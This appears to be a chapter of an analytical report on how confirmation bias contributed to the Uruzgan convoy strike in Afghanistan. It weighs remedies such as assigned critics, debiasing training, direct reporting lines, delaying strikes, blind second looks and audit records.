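The test with the tribes did not measure whether the method might help people consider a possibility they would otherwise overlook. The researchers gave everybody the four possibilities, and nearly all the analysts wrote them down, whether or not they had training. In Uruzgan the observers never seriously considered that the passengers might be travellers. If they had needed to fill in a column headed "travellers", they would have had to ask whether travellers would also carry rifles or stop to pray at dawn.

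Filling in a table takes too long for a check that lasts a few minutes, but the night officer in Kandahar had about two hours between the report of armed men at 05:36 and the end of his shift. A quicker version would be to ask whether travellers would also do what each new observation shows. Dhami and colleagues cite research on a similar technique, which found that people dismissed contrary evidence less readily after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way.

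### Assigned critics and people who really disagree

After the wrongful conviction in the murder case, the Dutch police began assigning critics to complex investigations. The critic, an investigator from outside the team, checks whether the evidence supports the team's theory and whether the team has pursued the alternatives. Lenz and colleagues report that critics can encourage reflection, but that the effects are subtle and depend heavily on whether the team's leader is open to criticism. The red teams in the Pentagon's 2022 plan are based on the same idea.

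An assigned critic's objection carries less information than a volunteer's. Suppose an analyst who speaks up only when she has real doubts objects to 40 per cent of civilian targets and 5 per cent of hostile ones. Her objection multiplies the odds that a target is civilian by eight, so odds of three to one that it is hostile fall to three to eight. An objection from a critic whose job is to object every time would leave the odds at three to one, unless he also found relevant evidence.

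Assigned critics should therefore look for facts, as the lawyer in Kandahar did when he asked how far the convoy was from Khod. A critic on the night shift could have asked the same question more than an hour earlier, at 06:40, when the convoy was already heading west. This would have required keeping an experienced officer awake. But the screeners already had real doubts that night, and listening to them would have been much better than assigning a critic.

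Critics may also hesitate to contradict colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed breast scans that either a colleague or an AI had read first. The odds that the second radiologist overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This may be relevant to Uruzgan, where the label came from frightened colleagues on the ground.

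A critic's review can become a formality over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after their hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patients' death rates did not change, which is reassuring but does not show which explanation is correct. If a critic objected to fewer strikes over time, the decline would be just as hard to interpret.

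### Training people to resist the bias

Telling people about confirmation bias does little to prevent it. Dror warns that trying to suppress a bias by willpower can make it worse. Training that includes practice and feedback has worked better.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered graduate business students a video game about a missing neighbour in which players had to make judgments that invited confirmation bias. After each level, the game showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems. One session took 80 to 100 minutes.

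In a separate class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was connected to the game. Only students who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the 290 students, 72.2 per cent of those not yet trained chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those already trained. That is a relative fall of 19 per cent (the paper's text gives 29 per cent, which does not match its own figures).

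Students chose their own training session, and that choice determined their group, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing only students who trained within a few days of the class, and the effect was at least as large. The effect also seemed to last, since students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had trained recently.

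Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. They gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, but not significantly more against it. Similar training might have stopped the Predator's pilot from counting about 200 glimpses of long objects as sightings of weapons. It would be less likely to make a crew notice what is missing, such as the passengers in the other two vehicles. The training is cheap and does not delay a strike because it takes place before the mission, but a commander should not assume that a trained crew is unbiased.

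### Getting a doubt to the person who decides

The screeners' doubt about the convoy's route at 07:10 had to pass through three people to reach the ground force commander. If each person passes on four doubts in five, about half reach the commander. A direct radio link from the senior screener to the JTAC would have removed two of those three people from the chain.

The evidence for giving analysts a direct line comes from strikes in which doubts repeatedly failed to get through, not from experiments. The drawback is that the line can distract. The Marine battalion in Sangin restricted analysts' comments because its men needed help within minutes. A narrower rule would let analysts use the line only to challenge a fact the strike depends on, such as who is firing in which direction. The screener in Uruzgan could have said in one sentence that the convoy had passed every road back to Khod.

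These reports would be more useful if they used neutral words, such as "driving west" instead of "flanking". Analysts should still be free to interpret what they see, as long as they describe it first and keep the two separate.

The wording of the question matters too. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more accurate probabilities when the question spelled out both possibilities. The commander could have asked how likely the convoy was to attack Khod rather than go somewhere else. Better wording takes almost no effort, but the pilot's mostly neutral reports had not reassured the men at Khod.

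### Waiting when nobody is in immediate danger

A doubt that reaches the commander is useful only if he acts on it. One possible rule is to delay the strike while a doubt is unresolved, unless someone would be in immediate danger during the delay.

Waiting can also get people killed. In the invented figures used earlier for the convoy's turn west, 55 convoys remained, of which 9 were on their way to attack Khod, 10 were Taliban units that had given up and 36 were groups of travellers. Attacking all 55 would mean attacking every group of travellers. If drones followed the convoys instead and lost track of one in ten, about one of the nine attacking convoys could approach the soldiers unseen. The ten Taliban units that had given up would get away, and might kill somebody another day. These harms are serious, but much smaller than the harm of attacking all 55 convoys.

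The case for another look is weaker when an attack is minutes away, so the rule should include an estimate of the time left. At 06:27 the convoy was six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops, and it then headed west. At 16 km/h, a speed it had rarely exceeded, it would have taken more than 20 minutes to cover six kilometres, even in a straight line. The helicopters were already in the air. The commander had time for another look at 07:10, even by his own later estimate that the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes.

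A blind look can be quick. In the experiment with X-rays, judging first added no significant time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own opinion first took 57 seconds longer per case on average, on a task of about 11 minutes. Leaving out participants who had not followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds. A delay of 92 seconds would have been long in Sangin, where only eight minutes passed between the pilot's report and the order to fire, but not in Uruzgan, where the strike was still an hour and a half away.

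### One last look at 07:10

The remedies can fit into one short procedure. At 07:10 it might have gone as follows:

1. The ground force commander states his claim and what would disprove it: "The convoy is driving round us to attack Khod. I am wrong if it passes the last road back."
2. An analyst who has not followed the mission gets the recent video and a map of the route, with Khod marked only as a village. She does not see the chat or hear what anyone thinks of the passengers.
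3. She writes down what she sees, what the picture cannot show, and how likely each explanation is, including that these are travellers. Her entry might read: "Three vehicles going west, past every turning to the village. Camera mostly on the first. Cannot tell who is in the others."
4. She then reads the intercepted radio calls and the screeners' reports, and adds a second entry that explains any change of mind.
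5. The JTAC hears both entries directly from her, along with any objection from the screeners, and repeats them to the commander.
6. The commander asks how soon the vehicles could reach his men. If there is time for another look and the claim is still in doubt, he waits, and says what he needs to see next and how close the vehicles may come before he reconsiders.

By the primary screener's account, the convoy had already failed the commander's test, so the commander would have had no good reason to attack it in self-defence. He could have asked the crew to point the camera at the SUV during the next stop, which began about 15 minutes later.

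The crew might still have missed the women, since the screeners reported none at that stop. But even without knowing who the passengers were, the commander could have seen that they were not about to attack him.

### Records for an auditor

A human signature on an approval form shows that somebody agreed with a label, but not whether they checked it. Forensic laboratories have faced the same difficulty. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool to help them manage what analysts learn and in what order. CSAFE (2025), the research centre that funded the work, notes that laboratories had received little concrete guidance until then. A strike cell could keep similar records of what each person learned and when.

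| Record | What it would help an auditor find out |
|---|---|
| The observer's first description, with the time and a log of what she had already seen and heard | Whether she formed a view before learning the label |
| The video she watched, with notes on what the camera covered | Whether "no women seen" meant anything |
| The commander's test of his own claim, with the time he stated it | Whether anyone changed the test after the result came in |
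| Her second entry, with reasons | Whether new facts changed her mind, or only the label |
| Each doubt, with the times an analyst sent it and the commander received it | Where a warning got stuck |
| Strikes that the check stopped or delayed, and what observers later learned about the targets | Whether the check ever stops a strike, and whether it stops the right ones |

The log kept in Kandahar on the night of the Uruzgan strike contained almost none of this. Its report of about fifty armed people did not show who had seen the weapons or how clearly.

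Staff can still fill in such records by rote, so an auditor also needs tests with known answers. Trainers could mix recordings of civilians into an exercise and label those recordings hostile. If there were 20 of them, a checker who catches 80% of mistakes would find about 16, compared with about four for one who catches 20%. The exercises might also keep observers alert, because Dror notes that people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter.
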